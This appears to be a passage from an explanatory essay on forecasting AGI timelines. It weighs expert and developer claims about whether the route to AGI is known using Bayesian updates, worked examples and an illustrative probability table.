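The natural way to estimate q is to count how often such judgements have been right, but past predictions of AGI can't be used for this. All 15 predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data that had come due by 2012 had failed. Nobody had built human-level AI by then, so they would have failed whether AGI was five years away or five hundred.

A useful record would cover many different problems and list every time a qualified person called one of them solved. Nobody seems to have compiled one. The cases here come from memory and favour dramatic successes and embarrassments, so the share of these judgments that proved correct is not a reliable estimate of q.

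The kind of work that remains helps decide whether to drop the prior. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes effort and money, from "insight", which takes a new idea. They think people can predict grind fairly well, especially if they are outsiders to the project, but they note that mathematicians rarely even try to predict when somebody will prove a famous conjecture. They would accept a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed. In those terms, q is the probability that only grind remains.

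They also summarise research finding that experts judge better on repetitive tasks that they can break into parts and check objectively, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. The protein contest met most of these conditions, but forecasts of AGI have met very few.

The judge's incentives matter too. Ansar and Flyvbjerg think Musk's optimistic schedules are mainly strategic, meant to motivate his staff and attract customers and investors. A person with such incentives may announce that the route is known whether or not it is. Suppose a forecaster starts with q = 10% and thinks a company's chief executive would make the claim with 90% probability if it were true and 60% if it were false. The executive is then only 1.5 times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false, so the claim raises q to about 14%. If independent assessors would make the claim with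 80% probability when it is true and 5% when it is false, the same claim from them raises q from 10% to 64%.

A self-interested judgement can still be right, though. SpaceX missed its dates in all fifteen missions, but it built the rockets. Its record is more a reason to expect delays, and so to lower B, than to doubt that its engineers know what they are building. Independent experts can also be too sceptical. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and Szilárd thought of the chain reaction within days.

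### Whether anyone knows the route to AGI

Some developers now say they know how to build advanced AI. In *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Two months later, Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. OpenAI has also set a date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it reported reaching its intermediate goal, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction.

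The best-known sceptics disagree with these developers about different things. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disputes that anyone has already built AGI. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he rejected the description of GPT-6 Astra as AGI. This disagreement is about whether a system has passed the test, so a precise test could settle it.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). But he is not sceptical about AGI in general, and has founded a company to build systems that learn how the physical world works. A forecaster who takes him seriously should give his route its own weight and its own chance of success by the deadline, instead of giving all the remaining weight to the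 prior.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, mainly disputes the timing. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he put AGI about a decade away and described the remaining problems as difficult but solvable. He drew on his five years leading Tesla's self-driving work. He said that raising reliability from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as raising it from 99% to 99.9%, and that an impressive demonstration may come near the start of that process.

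The next table puts these positions into the formula for AGI by the end of 2036, with S at 5%. The values are illustrative, and none of these people has given them.

| Position | q | B | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers know the route and need only a few years | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| The route is broadly right, but about a decade of work remains | 80% | 50% | 41% |
| Language models are a dead end, and nobody knows another route | 5% | 80% | 9% |

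The evidence does not justify a value of q near 0 or 1. A high value is hard to defend because developers have money and reputations at stake, their goal is far less precisely defined than predicting the shape of a protein, and their claims resemble those of Simon and Minsky, who were equally well qualified. But Simon and Minsky had only small programs that worked on narrow problems, whereas today's systems can already do a substantial part of AI research. Highly qualified people still disagree about whether a new insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala conclude that outsiders usually cannot tell who is right when experts are strongly divided. If q is between 0.2 and 0.6, the formula with B = 80% gives a forecast between 20% and 50%, of which the prior contributes at most four percentage points.

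Whether OpenAI meets its March 2028 date for an automated researcher will provide some of the feedback that earlier forecasters lacked. Suppose a forecaster puts q, the probability that the developers are right about the route, at 50%. She thinks OpenAI has a 60% chance of meeting the date if they are right and a 1% chance if they are wrong. If OpenAI misses the date, she should lower q to 29%. If it succeeds, she should raise q to 98%, provided that someone outside the company has confirmed the result.
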